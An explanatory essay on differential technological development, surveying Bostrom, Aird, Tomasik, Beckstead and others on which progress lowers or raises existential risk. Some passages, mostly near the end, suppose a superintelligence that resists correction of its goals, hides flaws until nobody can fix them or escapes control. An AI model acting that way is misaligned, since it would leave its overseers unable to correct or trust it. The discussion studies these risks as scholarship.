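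Bostrom did not think that more technology, coordination or insight is always good. He thought a civilisation might be doomed if it acquires certain technologies before it has enough insight and coordination. He compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which will crash if it burns just enough fuel to hover and has to burn fuel faster for a while to escape the Earth's gravity. Humanity, he thought, should likewise look for a safe path through a dangerous period rather than try to stay where it is. As in 2002, his argument concerned the order of events, but he now applied it to the growth of insight and coordination as well as technology. He admitted that, unlike the rocket's fuel problem, minimising existential risk has no known solution.

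Bostrom also saw risks in promoting foresight and coordination. Speculative warnings could give governments an excuse for aggression, oppressive security agencies or restrictions on civil liberties, which could easily increase existential risk. Coordination strong enough to monitor the whole world's population could lead to permanent totalitarian rule without adequate safeguards.

He was more hopeful about general improvements in society's ability to recognise and act on important truths. These might come from better teaching methods, advances in philosophy, or prediction markets, where people bet on future events. He argued that if reducing existential risk is among the most deserving causes, a society better at recognising such causes will spend more on it. Nobody has to know in advance which discovery will matter for this argument to hold, but people who see the truth more clearly must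 also act on it. Bostrom's own example of the nuclear arms race shows that they may not.

Bostrom's definition of technology also widened, starting before Muehlhauser and Salamon made their proposal. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) described technology "in a wide sense" as including methods, techniques and principles for designing institutions. He was explaining long-term economic growth, which he thought depended on all of these. In 2019 he added scientific ideas, organisational techniques, ideologies, concepts and memes (ideas or habits that spread from person to person). This time his concern was risk, and he wanted to allow for the possibility that an ideology or a scientific idea, as well as a machine, could be a black ball.

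Muehlhauser and Salamon widened Bostrom's rule because answers in decision theory are not technologies. But if a concept counts as a technology, Bostrom's rule already covers those answers, along with new designs for institutions, and the two proposals are nearly the same. According to the EA Forum's entry, his proposal is then roughly equivalent to differential progress, the widest of the three concepts. On a narrower reading of "technology", it is a special case of differential progress.

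Bostrom still used the principle somewhat differently. His 2019 examples were mostly technologies in the ordinary sense, and he treated changes in people's motives, policing and global governance as separate ways to protect civilisation. A blueprint for a world authority is a technology under his wide definition, but a decision by governments to establish the authority, or a change in what people want, is not obviously one.

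### Aird's three nested concepts

By 2020 writers were using "differential progress" as well as the two older terms, and Aird had not seen anyone explain whether it was just an abbreviation. He proposed a separate meaning, "prioritizing risk-reducing developments over risk-increasing developments", which he adapted from the 2012 definition by removing "intellectual" and replacing "progress" with "developments". In his scheme, differential technological development is part of differential intellectual progress, which is part of differential progress. He used "technology" in its narrow sense and thought Bostrom had done the same. That reading of Bostrom is plausible for the 2002 paper, but the 2009 and 2019 definitions count against it for his later work.

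The outer category covers changes that don't depend on new ideas. Someone had to invent democracy, for example, but if a country adopts it after its people already know about it, the change is mainly political. Aird's other possible examples included the spread of pacifism and emotional stability, which might reduce risk, and of nationalism and egoism, which might increase it. He did not claim to know that any of them had these effects, and he put economic growth in both groups because its effect is so disputed. He thought Tomasik's essay belonged in this wider category despite its title, because it discusses many such changes.

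Even the widest concept does not include every good action. Giving out bed nets to prevent infant deaths may be worthwhile because of the lives it saves, regardless of its effect on existential risk. Conversely, if a technology would greatly improve people's lives and carries only a tiny risk, delaying it could count as differential progress and still be a mistake.

Readers of the post questioned the word "progress", and one objected that a slowdown in something harmful should not count as progress. Aird answered that he meant any fairly lasting change, good or bad. He would have preferred "development" in all three names, but he worried that changing terms already in use would cause confusion. The 2012 phrase "risk-increasing intellectual progress" makes sense without this neutral meaning, because a faster algorithm can be progress in computing and still make the world more dangerous. The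 neutral meaning is needed only when the concept includes things like the spread of nationalism, which few people would call progress of any kind.

Another reader could not tell where intellectual progress ended, since putting any idea into practice takes a lot of intellectual work. Aird first separated a narrow meaning, adding to what humanity as a whole knows, from a broader one that also includes individuals learning what others already know. He thought Tomasik's usage included education and Wikipedia, and he was content to follow it. The narrow meaning is closer to the ordinary idea of a discovery, but the broader one has an advantage for reducing risk, because a safety method does little good if the people who need it don't know about it.

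The reader then pointed out that people learn something in almost every social change, so under the broader meaning all progress might be intellectual. Aird replied that a change counts as intellectual progress if someone had to learn something for it to happen. If a teacher explains how democracy works and a student supports it for that reason, the student's new knowledge is part of the cause. If a rousing speech makes a listener enthusiastic about democracy, the listener also learns that the speaker is good, but that knowledge does not produce the enthusiasm. Aird suggested a parallel test for differential technological development, in which a change in technology is a necessary step.

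The reader accepted this answer, which explains why learning can accompany a change without making the change intellectual. But it is hard to apply. Aird said that a person who supports democracy after realising that it will win their friends' approval has acted on new knowledge, while a person who picks up the same enthusiasm automatically has not. An observer could seldom tell these two people apart. The two tests also don't guarantee that one concept falls within the other, since a vaccine stockpile can save lives through a change in the available technology even if nobody had to learn anything new.

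### Five cases

The table applies the concepts to five developments, assuming that each lowers existential risk. It treats Bostrom's proposal separately under the ordinary meaning of "technology" and under his 2019 definition.

| Development | Differential technological development, ordinary meaning | Differential technological development, 2019 meaning | Differential intellectual progress | Differential progress |
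|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vaccine platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A proof in decision theory | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A treaty design | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A popular course on forecasting | No | Doubtful | Yes, if learning known ideas counts | Yes |
| A fall in nationalism | No | Doubtful | Depends on the cause | Yes |

A vaccine platform is a method of making vaccines that scientists can adapt quickly to a new virus. It belongs under every heading because developing one takes research and produces a technology. Muehlhauser and Salamon widened the proposal because of advances like a proof in decision theory, which adds to knowledge without producing a device and counts as a technology only if concepts do.

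Lawyers and political scientists first have to design the treaty, and then governments have to sign and obey it. Working out how to verify compliance is intellectual progress, and Bostrom's 2019 definition covers the resulting design. Governments may also learn something as they negotiate, but if they already understood the design and lacked only the will to adopt it, their adopting it is differential progress but not intellectual progress.

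The classification of the forecasting course depends on whether spreading known ideas counts as intellectual progress. The teachers may add nothing to what experts know, but their students learn to make better predictions. This is intellectual progress in Aird's broader sense, but someone who reserves the term for new discoveries would place the course only in the widest category. Forecasting methods are technologies in Bostrom's wide sense, but he did not specify whether teaching an existing method counts as developing it.

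A decline in nationalism counts as differential intellectual progress under Aird's test if people become less hostile to a neighbouring country because they learn that their beliefs about it were false. If their feelings soften without that discovery, the decline is only differential progress. An ideology counts as a technology under the 2019 definition, but a decline in its popularity fits better under Bostrom's "preference modification", which he discussed separately from the principle.

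Bostrom thought the value of such a change depends on who has the power to cause a disaster. If a technology lets almost anyone kill on a huge scale, halving the number of people willing to do so might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a few such people, or even one, could be enough to cause a disaster. If the danger is war between a handful of powerful states, a more peaceful attitude in even a few of them could help a great deal. He observed that a military technology that rewards striking first would be much less alarming if the rival states felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

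## Which intellectual progress lowers risk and which raises it

A funder can use the 2012 definition to decide what to support only if they can tell which intellectual progress lowers risk and which raises it. This is often hard because the same discovery can help both the people who create a danger and the people who guard against it.

### Tomasik's sorting of fields

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik tentatively judged whole fields, favouring those most likely to help people become more peaceful, democratic and thoughtful before they acquire tools that could do permanent harm.

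| Field or activity | Tomasik's judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Social science | Probably good | It helps people cooperate and build better institutions |
| Humanities and pure natural science | Can be good, but probably less so for the same effort | They improve thinking about values and about how the world works |
| Technology as a whole | Possibly harmful on balance | Powerful tools may arrive before people know how to use them well |
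| General education | Unclear | It speeds up technology as well as wisdom |
| Forecasting methods and prediction markets | Promising but uncertain | They improve policy but may also speed up technology |
| Cognitive enhancement | Unclear | There are serious arguments on both sides |
| Computer hardware and artificial consciousness | Probably harmful | They bring advanced AI closer |

He found economic growth as hard to classify as education.

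Tomasik mainly wanted to judge the side effects of things people do anyway. If a cousin asked what to study, these considerations would push him slightly towards recommending physics and philosophy over electrical engineering. He did not want everyone to give up science for philosophy. He thought the hard sciences teach a clarity that can resolve philosophical confusions, and that anyone who hopes to steer technology has to understand it. He also guessed that MIRI's direct work on AI achieved more per dollar than encouraging reflection in general, though not vastly more.

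Education's effect on risk depends on which work it speeds up most. In the earlier example, the weapon is due in 20 years and the defence in 30. If better schooling speeds up both by a quarter, they arrive in years 16 and 24, and the unprotected period shrinks from 10 years to 8. If it speeds up the weapon by half and the defence by only a quarter, they arrive in about years 13 and 24, and the unprotected period grows to nearly 11 years. Tomasik therefore preferred education that crosses disciplines and includes philosophy.

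Better forecasting can both lower and raise risk, since a method that helps a health ministry prepare for an epidemic can also help an army choose its next weapon. The researcher Carl Shulman had suggested forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and "science courts" to improve how institutions react to AI and other developments. Tomasik replied that these would also indirectly speed up technology, and wondered whether they would accelerate arms races if militaries used them. Bostrom was more hopeful about such tools.

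Even reflection can do harm if only some people practise it. Tomasik reasoned that if the people pursuing fast technological breakthroughs carry on at the same pace while the rest of society slows down to think, the cautious people will have less chance of influencing the outcome. He also considered what would happen if the United States slowed its technological growth and China did not. He thought it could be slightly worse for China to control the future, because of its more authoritarian government and lower concern for animals. But he guessed that this mattered much less than the danger of faster technology for the whole planet, because most non-military technology crosses borders, China could catch up in humane concern within a few decades, and the United States tended to set the pace in military technology.

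He also warned that his generalisations were only true on average. He compared them to the claim that girls are better at language than boys, which he took to be true on average although the two groups overlap hugely. An average can guide a decision about a whole category, such as whether a government should pay for more engineering courses, but it is a poor guide to a particular job or project. The internet, for instance, is a technology, but it made Wikipedia possible and so helped to spread knowledge of every kind.

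### Making people smarter

Cognitive enhancement means improving memory, attention or reasoning, for example with drugs or genetic changes. Bostrom was enthusiastic about it in 2002, and in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* he considered arguments on both sides. According to an outline of the book's reasoning, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, one argument for slowing enhancement is that it is itself a possible path to superintelligence, so it could bring that danger closer. An argument against slowing it is that smarter people would be better able to solve the control problem, making sure that a superintelligence does not act against human interests.

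The effect of cognitive enhancement on AI risk depends partly on whether safety or capability work gains more from it. Engineers who build AI can usually learn by trial and error, because a program that fails in the laboratory does little damage. People who must make a superintelligence safe on the first attempt depend more on foresight and abstract reasoning. If enhancement mainly improves foresight, it should help safety work more.

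Cognitively enhanced researchers would still choose what to work on. In *Superintelligence odds and ends III*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) called the proportion of AI researchers who cared about the control problem "dismally low". If one researcher in 50 works on it, a drug that doubles everyone's output adds 49 researchers' worth of other AI work for every one researcher's worth of safety work. The ratio stays the same, but both kinds of work speed up, leaving less calendar time for safety measures that need it, such as treaties. Muehlhauser listed arguments on both sides but expected enhancement to do more harm than good, and pointed out that smarter people are not necessarily more rational.

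The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in a 2008 article on the perils of cognitive enhancement, and in their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*, that enhancement would speed up the science behind weapons capable of destroying the world, while human moral dispositions have barely changed since people lived as hunter-gatherers. Only a few states acquired such power in the twentieth century, through nuclear weapons, but Persson and Savulescu expected many more people, perhaps millions, to acquire comparable power in this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology or AI. They concluded that improving people's moral character, by biomedical means if necessary, is urgent. As Gordon and Ragonese explain in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, this argument gives at least one good reason to oppose further cognitive enhancement if safe and effective moral enhancement is a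 long way off.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a small minority matters. Suppose one person in 100,000 would destroy humanity if able to, and 1,000 people have the necessary skill. The chance that at least one of them is willing is about 1 per cent. If enhancement raises the number of skilled people to 100,000, the chance rises to about 63 per cent. A moral treatment that halves the share of willing people lowers it only to 39 per cent. Bringing the risk back to 1 per cent would require a treatment that reduces that share a hundredfold, or defenders who are far better at stopping attacks.

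Critics replied that the two kinds of enhancement are harder to separate than this suggests. The bioethicist John Harris objected that the proposal would delay life-saving progress. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, pointed out that faster science, helped by cognitive enhancement, could make dramatic moral enhancement possible. Gordon and Ragonese likewise argued that holding back cognitive enhancement threatens the development of the moral enhancement that Persson and Savulescu want. These replies show that delay has drawbacks, but not that the moral treatment would come before the weapon, which was Persson and Savulescu's concern.

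Adam Carter and Emma Gordon went further in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014), arguing that anyone who tries to improve a person's thinking must partly aim at moral goods, because some of these are essential to thinking well. Someone who refuses to listen to opponents, for example, may reason badly as well as treat them unfairly. This is plausible for wisdom in a broad sense, but less reassuring about a skilled virologist with a grudge, who may need only technical ability to do harm. Andersson attacked the other half of the proposal in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable* (2014). The objection in his title is that the need for moral enhancement is also the reason it will fail. People too selfish or short-sighted to deal with climate change, for instance, might not choose to become less selfish.

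Much of the disagreement comes from thinking about different threats. The control problem is mainly a danger of mistakes, which intelligence helps people avoid. Persson and Savulescu feared malice, which intelligence makes more effective. A policy can take both into account by choosing whom or what to improve. Bostrom and Roache's *Smart Policy* recommended a broad range of measures to protect and enhance the thinking of both institutions and individuals. A public health agency that reasons better gives a lone attacker little help, whereas a drug on general sale is available to everyone, including attackers. But institutions can have bad aims too. Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) warned that intelligence augmentation might help against a superintelligence that escapes control but also create new opportunities for misuse.

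### Faster computers

Computer hardware is a clearer case, because Bostrom and Tomasik both thought faster progress was probably bad. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to part of Bostrom's chapter 14, and Tomasik's essay list his main reasons:

- Faster hardware may bring general AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare.
- Developers with more computing power need less understanding. They may rely on brute-force methods, which produce systems that are harder to predict.
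- Hardware may run ahead of software, so that progress is very abrupt once someone finds the right program.
- Cheaper computing lets more groups compete, including small or extreme ones that care less about safety.

The third reason is what Bostrom called a computing overhang, in which hardware becomes good enough for human-level AI before anyone finds the program. Suppose the program arrives ten years after the hardware, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years. The developers can then immediately run 32 copies for what one would have cost ten years earlier. Bostrom saw a possible advantage in such a fast change, because one group would be more likely to gain control and could then prevent later conflict. But it would also leave everyone else less time to respond.

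Tomasik doubted that brute force is always worse. Simulating a human brain takes enormous computing power, but the result might be easier to control than a more mathematical AI because it would resemble a person. The reading-group guide summarises Bostrom's doubts about this possibility. People trying to copy a brain might learn just enough to build an AI that borrows from the brain without inheriting anyone's values. Even if they succeeded, someone might later build a different kind of AI, so humanity would go through two dangerous transitions. Bostrom thought brain emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but could not say whether it would lower the total risk.

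The strongest argument for hardware progress is that earlier progress made the internet possible, and with it much of the discussion of AI risk. Bostrom answered that existing hardware was good enough for many communication and deliberation tools. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in *Superintelligence 27*, replied that people could have made the same judgement at almost any time and been wrong. In the 1960s, for example, computers probably seemed powerful enough already. Her reply weakens Bostrom's claim that most of the benefits have arrived, but it does not affect his other reasons.

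Amodei also questioned whether waiting is as safe as Bostrom assumed. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, yet nobody has seen a sign of a civilisation spreading among them. Some step between a lifeless planet and such a civilisation must be extremely difficult, an idea known as the Great Filter. If that step lies in humanity's future, it is probably not a superintelligence that takes over the universe, because any that arose on other planets would be visible. The danger would more likely be something that comes before AI, and slower hardware would leave people exposed to it for longer. This is a reason to hurry only if the difficult step lies ahead, and that step may instead have been the origin of life.

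### Advancing a danger so that people take it seriously

Some researchers defend dangerous work on the grounds that it will alarm people into preparing. Bostrom called this kind of reasoning "second-guessing", and Haggstrom quotes his main example, an argument Bostrom took from the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler. In this argument, a technology carries great risks, so society needs a long period of serious preparation. Society will prepare only when it takes the technology seriously, which will happen only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts earlier takes longer to succeed because it begins with cruder tools, so it gives society more time to prepare. The conclusion is that people who fear the technology should begin building it now.

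Suppose a project that starts today would take 40 years, while one that starts in 20 years would take 25. Starting today brings the technology forward from year 45 to year 40, but it gives society 40 years of preparation instead of 25. This argument for starting early works if nobody prepares until the project begins. If people can prepare before the project begins, by studying the danger and discussing it in public, starting early cuts their preparation time from 45 years to 40.

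Steve Grand, a developer of artificial creatures, hoped that building simple conscious ones would make people ask hard questions about what it means to be alive. Tomasik replied that existing technical work already gave philosophers plenty to discuss. He and Bostrom also distrusted this kind of argument because it can justify any position on technological speed. A researcher can argue for slowing a technology to leave time for reflection, or for speeding it up to prompt reflection.

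Bostrom also objected, and Haggstrom agreed, that if people say whatever they think will produce the best reaction, others can no longer find out what they believe. One reader of *Superintelligence 27* suggested promoting robotics, which he thought fairly harmless, because visible progress would make the public take AI risk more seriously. He admitted the connection was "probably pretty tangential". If the public later noticed this, they might trust the next warning less.

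Haggstrom worked on projects that ultimately aimed at general AI, and he rejected second-guessing as a defence of this work. He argued instead that what matters is the ratio between progress on AI and progress on the control problem, and that by joining the field he could persuade more of its members to care about control. This defence is easier to check than second-guessing, because it fails if a worried researcher spends ten years in the field and changes nobody's mind.

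### Whether wisdom helps every set of values

Tomasik argued that people with very different values could all support greater wisdom. A wiser society has more knowledge and more ways to compromise, so each group should get more of what it wants. One exception he gave was shelters built to preserve civilisation through a near-extinction disaster. Many altruists support them because they want humanity to survive and settle space. Tomasik thought people whose main aim is to reduce suffering should probably oppose them, since shelters make space settlement more likely without making the settlers more humane.

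Suppose 10 people actively support shelters and 1 opposes them, and the amount of work done equals supporters minus opponents, or 9 units. If better education makes a hundred times as many people care about the question, in the same proportions, there will be 1,000 supporters and 100 opponents, and 900 units of work. The opponents' share of opinion is the same, but the outcome is a hundred times worse by their standards. In an election they would have lost by the same proportion both times, so education would not have changed the result.

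Cooperation may still help opponents of the shelters. If both sides understand each other better, supporters might agree to add safeguards against future suffering. Tomasik expected wisdom to benefit most groups and hoped that cases like the shelters were rare. A working shelter lowers existential risk in Bostrom's sense, so his definition counts it as a gain. But Tomasik said he would personally replace "risk" with "suffering" in the 2012 definition, and by that standard the shelter is probably a loss.

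### Safety research that makes AI more useful

Some research advances both AI safety and AI capability, so it is hard to advance one ahead of the other. Christiano, for example, helped develop a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. The method made language models more likely to do what users wanted, and also helped turn them into products people would pay for.

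A safer system can produce more accidents if people respond by relying on it more. If a technique halves the chance that an AI system fails badly in any one use, but companies then use the system in three times as many critical places, the expected number of bad failures rises by half. The extra income from wider use may also pay for more powerful systems. But developers may ignore a safety method that makes their product worse, so methods with commercial benefits are the most likely to spread.

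Research projects differ in how much they advance safety and how much they advance capabilities. Research on how to detect deception in a model may improve safety with little effect on what the model can do. Research that makes a model reliable over long tasks makes it more capable, whatever the researchers intended. In 2024 Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, listed both safety evaluations and ways of getting useful work out of potentially dangerous AIs among current projects (Collier and Crawford, in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*). Evaluations can give developers a reason to stop, but the second kind of project gives them a reason to keep running a dangerous system.

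By 2026 the same question applied to AI that does AI research. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reported policy ideas for managing this development. One is to speed up research that makes automated AI research safer, either by improving the models or by making society more resilient. Another is to shift computing power and talent towards running existing models and finding new uses for them. This could slow the most dangerous work without reducing the benefits, because chips that are serving customers can't be used to train a stronger model at the same time. But the revenue from those customers can buy more chips later. Making society more resilient has fewer such side effects, since protecting a hospital against computer attacks does not make anyone's AI more powerful.

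Another proposal is to extend the American lead in AI so that the United States has more time to manage the risks. This would help only if the United States used the time for safety and its rivals did not respond by racing harder. The proposals leave open how much a given piece of safety research would also advance AI capabilities.

Even research that only improves control may not lower the total risk. Nielsen argued that the basic problem is how much power a superintelligence gives its operator or itself. A perfectly obedient system would be extremely dangerous in the hands of a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that sought weapons capable of killing nearly everyone. Control research removes one danger but makes the system more useful to malicious operators, so it needs to come with limits on who can use the system.

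The effect of supporting a line of work also depends on whether it would happen anyway. In his earlier notes, Nielsen described the alignment problem as aligning a liberal society's values and institutions, including its markets, with differential technological development. Companies already have a reason to pay for safety work that improves their products. A charity that funds the same work may have little effect, good or bad, but it may be the only funder of safety work that nobody can sell.

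### Doubts that anyone can predict the effect

Writers in the progress movement, which studies and promotes scientific, technological and economic growth, doubt that people can make these judgements well. Jason Crawford, one of its leading writers, told Collier that he did not think differential technological development was impossible, and that people "can and should steer what technologies are created". He complained that he heard much more abstract advocacy of the idea than analysis of what to do in particular fields. Without that analysis, he thought, the idea quickly turns into calls to slow or stop a whole field. To show how hard prediction is, he cited Bostrom's 2002 ranking of nanotechnology as a greater danger than AI.

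In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can ever separate "the lions from the lambs". He also thought most first guesses about the coming changes were wrong, and he trusted a long series of small, correct decisions more than any general plan. His argument is a strong objection to sorting whole fields once and for all, but a weaker one to judging individual projects and revising those judgements as evidence comes in, which is close to what he recommended.

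Collier defended explicit models as an aid to this kind of judgement because building one exposed assumptions she had not noticed. She distrusted their results when they went against common sense, since a spreadsheet easily leaves out something important. A model by Nick Beckstead shows both the benefit and the limits. In *Differential Technological Development: Some Early Thinking*, written for the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2015, he asked whether faster progress towards advanced AI would raise or lower the risk of human extinction.

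Beckstead started from a survey of people at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median respondent put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. He spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, which gives about 0.165 points a year. He also assumed that safe advanced AI would make the other risks negligible, so if AI arrived a year sooner, humanity would avoid about 0.165 points of other risk. The lost year of preparation would cancel that benefit if it raised the risk from AI by the same amount, which is about 3.3 per cent of the original 5 points.

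Whether AI arriving sooner lowers the total risk of extinction depends on how quickly safety research works. In Beckstead's example, 20 more years of research would halve the AI risk from 5 per cent to 2.5, a reduction of 0.125 points a year. AI arriving a year sooner would then reduce the total risk slightly. But if 10 years of research were enough to halve the AI risk, each lost year would add 0.25 points, and arriving sooner would make extinction more likely. The effect reverses at about 15 years, and nobody can estimate the productivity of future safety research that precisely.

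The answer also depends on the size of the other risks. A 1.2 per cent rise in AI risk cancels the benefit of a year's speed-up if AI is as dangerous as everything else combined, but it takes a rise of nearly 12 per cent if AI is only a tenth as dangerous. Beckstead had little confidence in the survey's estimates, and noted that the other risks would not arrive evenly over time. If AI is due in 2050 and nanotechnology in 2060, for instance, bringing AI forward does nothing to reduce the risk from nanotechnology. He concluded that the net effect was very unclear. This is a good reason to distrust a confident verdict on AI progress as a whole, though the effects of some individual projects may be clearer.

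Some projects look good on almost any assumptions. Collier and Crawford both supported research on far-ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs. Collier valued it as protection against an engineered pandemic, while Crawford hoped it would nearly eliminate ordinary respiratory disease. People who disagree about the probability of a pandemic can still agree to fund the research, and it offers little to anyone trying to build a weapon.

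### Questions to ask about a project

Someone who has to assess a particular project can use these cases to ask:

1. Which risk would the project reduce, and who would have to use the results for that to happen? A safety method that no developer adopts reduces nothing.
2. What else would it speed up, and by how much?
3. Would someone else do the work soon anyway? If so, funding it changes little, and so does refusing to.
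4. Who would benefit first? A tool for careful institutions has different effects from one that is equally useful to a lone attacker.
5. Would the verdict survive reasonable changes in the estimates? Beckstead's did not.
6. Does it depend on values that other people affected by the project reject, as with the disaster shelters?
7. Could the same argument justify doing the opposite? If so, the assessor should look for evidence that does not depend on guessing how the public will react.
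8. What would show that the verdict was wrong, and could anyone still stop or change the project by then?

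## Why philosophy and strategy were put before AI

Between 2011 and 2014 a small group of writers, most of whom worked at or near MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that some old philosophical questions needed answers before someone built a machine far more intelligent than its makers. People have disagreed about what is good since at least ancient Greece, and civilisation has managed without an agreed answer. These writers doubted that it could continue to do so once such a machine existed.

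Muehlhauser and Salamon relied on this argument in 2012 when they widened Bostrom's proposal beyond technologies. It has four steps:

1. The first superhuman AI may improve itself quickly or gain enough power to resist correction, so its makers may get only one attempt.
2. From then on, the AI will act on whatever goals and rules of choice it has.
3. Making those goals and rules safe requires answers in value theory and decision theory that nobody has.
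4. Someone therefore has to find the answers before anyone builds the AI.

Trial and error may not work with a superintelligence. A machine built to make as much of something as possible has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because less of it would then be made, and the machine may hide the flaw until nobody can correct it. But if AI improves gradually, people will probably meet the same flaws in weaker systems first. If a design has a 10 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw and there is only one attempt, the chance of catastrophe is also 10 per cent. If engineers would catch and repair nine in ten such flaws, the chance is 1 per cent. The philosophy is therefore urgent only to the extent that the engineering forecast in the first step is right.

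### Values and rational choice

Value theory seemed necessary because even a simple moral view leaves decisive questions open. For example, programmers who accept hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad, might instruct a superintelligence to make the best possible world by that standard. Which world is best then depends on whether two exact copies of a happy brain state contain twice as much pleasure as one. If they do, the best world may be one in which computers run the same blissful moment trillions of times. If the copies add nothing, that world is worth hardly more than a single happy moment, so programmers who were right about hedonism could still lose almost all the possible value by answering this question wrongly.

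Bostrom listed other questions of this kind in *Superintelligence*, such as how to weigh a pleasure's intensity against its length and what to do about a tiny chance of an enormous pleasure. If programmers have an 80 per cent chance of getting each of ten such questions right, their chance of getting all ten right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Bostrom thought that anyone who tried to write the correct values directly into a machine would almost certainly fail.

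Blackmail shows why decision theory mattered too. Suppose someone threatens to do 100 units of damage unless an AI hands over something worth 10. An AI that compares its options once the threat has arrived will give in, because losing 10 is better than losing 100. Anyone who can predict this has a reason to threaten it. If everyone knows that an AI never gives in, blackmailers have little reason to threaten it, since carrying out the threat would leave them worse off. Bostrom pointed out that an AI that gives in might not recognise the advantage of never giving in until it had received a credible threat, when it would be too late.

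He was less worried about mistakes in a machine's starting beliefs, because evidence tends to correct them. If one machine starts by giving a hypothesis a 1 per cent chance and another gives it 50 per cent, evidence that favours the hypothesis by 10,000 to 1 takes both above 99 per cent. But no evidence can move a machine that starts at exactly zero. A flawed decision theory is harder to repair, because the machine would use that theory to decide whether to replace it.

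### Earlier versions of the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the organisation that became MIRI, had been making parts of this case for years. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) he objected to a small team of programmers permanently fixing humanity's values, including their own generation's moral errors. In his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* he separated technical failure, in which a system doesn't work as its makers intended, from philosophical failure, in which it does but they intended the wrong thing. His example of philosophical failure was the honest and intelligent people who advocated communism in the nineteenth century. He also warned that engineers can't invent safety at the last moment and attach it to a finished machine.

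Muehlhauser added questions of strategy. *So You Want to Save the World*, a list of open problems he posted on LessWrong around the start of 2012, covers both an AI's design and goals and what people should do in the meantime. The strategic questions include which technologies to speed up relative to others and how to avoid an AI arms race. Someone could solve every technical problem on the list and still publish the work in a way that helped the least careful developer.

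Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also worked on cryptography and decision theory, was less optimistic about solving the philosophy in time. In 2011 he suggested that people could try to raise a generation of exceptionally intelligent researchers, for instance through embryo selection, and hold back AI until they had grown up. Dai accepted that the philosophy was necessary but concluded that the people then alive might be the wrong ones to attempt it.

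### What a discovery is worth

Bostrom called part of the last chapter of *Superintelligence* "Philosophy with a deadline". He opened it with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that its winner was capable of doing something important but didn't do it.

The joke rests on the claim that someone who proves a theorem contributes only by making the proof available earlier than it would otherwise have been. If another mathematician would have found it five years later, the first one has given the world five years of access to the proof, which may be worth much less than the proof itself. Bostrom allowed that an earlier date can matter a great deal if people use the result at once or build on it in other important and urgent work. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, adds that the mathematician who would have found the proof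 later now does something else, so the full effect of a discovery includes a long chain of changes in who works on what.

Bostrom thought that a superintelligence, or even moderately enhanced humans, would answer fundamental questions in science and philosophy better than anyone can today. He therefore advised people to postpone some of these questions and focus on making sure such successors will exist.

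An example with invented numbers shows which questions can wait. In it, the transition to superintelligence comes in year 30 and carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. A team can get the answer to any one question ten years sooner.

| Question | Answer arrives without the team | Answer arrives with the team | Risk at the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What time fundamentally is | Year 31, from better minds | Year 21 | 10% either way |
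| A safety question that others will soon solve | Year 28 | Year 18 | Unchanged |
| A safety question that others will solve slightly too late | Year 35 | Year 25 | Falls from 10% to 8% |
| A safety question that is far from solved | Year 50 | Year 40 | 10% either way |

The team gains ten years in every row, but the gain lowers the risk only where the deadline falls between the two dates. In that case, it also does more for the eternal questions than working on them directly would. If humanity's successors could enjoy the answers for a million years, raising the chance that they exist by 2 percentage points adds an average of 20,000 years of having the answers, compared with ten years for the team that studied time. This comparison will not persuade anyone who gives little weight to the distant future.

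Uncertainty about the date of the transition makes more questions urgent. Suppose the transition is equally likely at any time between years 20 and 60, and having an answer in time lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. Moving the answer from year 35 to year 25 has a one in four chance of making it arrive in time when it otherwise wouldn't, which lowers the expected risk by half a percentage point. Moving an answer from year 50 to year 40 has the same chance, so a question that looked hopeless when the date was fixed becomes as good a choice as the one that was slightly late.

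Bostrom's comparison assumes that talent transfers from one subject to another, but a topologist who would make a mediocre safety researcher may do more good by staying in topology. Pure theory can also have uses that nobody planned, as number theory did in the encryption that now protects bank payments. These are reasons not to move every mathematician to other work, though they do little to show that a typical theorem is urgent.

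### What Bostrom would do first

Bostrom wanted people to work on important problems that need to be solved before the transition to superintelligence. The solutions should help across a wide range of scenarios, and people with very different moral views should find the means acceptable. The problems should also be elastic, meaning that a little extra effort makes a noticeable difference. Few problems meet all these conditions.

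| Work | Bostrom's judgement in 2014 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic analysis | Do first | People do not know even whether some changes would help or harm |
| Building capacity | Do first | A capable group can move to whatever turns out to matter |
| Technical work on AI safety | Worth doing with care | Some results would also bring powerful AI closer |
| Good practice among AI researchers | Worth promoting | Safety methods are useless if developers ignore them |
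| Kindness and world peace | Important, but not a priority | A few more people would make little difference |
| Metaphysics and most pure mathematics | Postpone | Better minds can do it later |
| AI problems that help capability more than control | Avoid | Solving them does harm |

Strategic analysis looks for what Bostrom called crucial considerations, which are ideas or facts that would overturn a plan rather than adjust it. For example, in 2002 he advised getting superintelligence early. If waiting would make superintelligence much safer, someone who had spent a career hastening it would have done more harm than good. Knowing this would be worth more to that person than any gain in efficiency.

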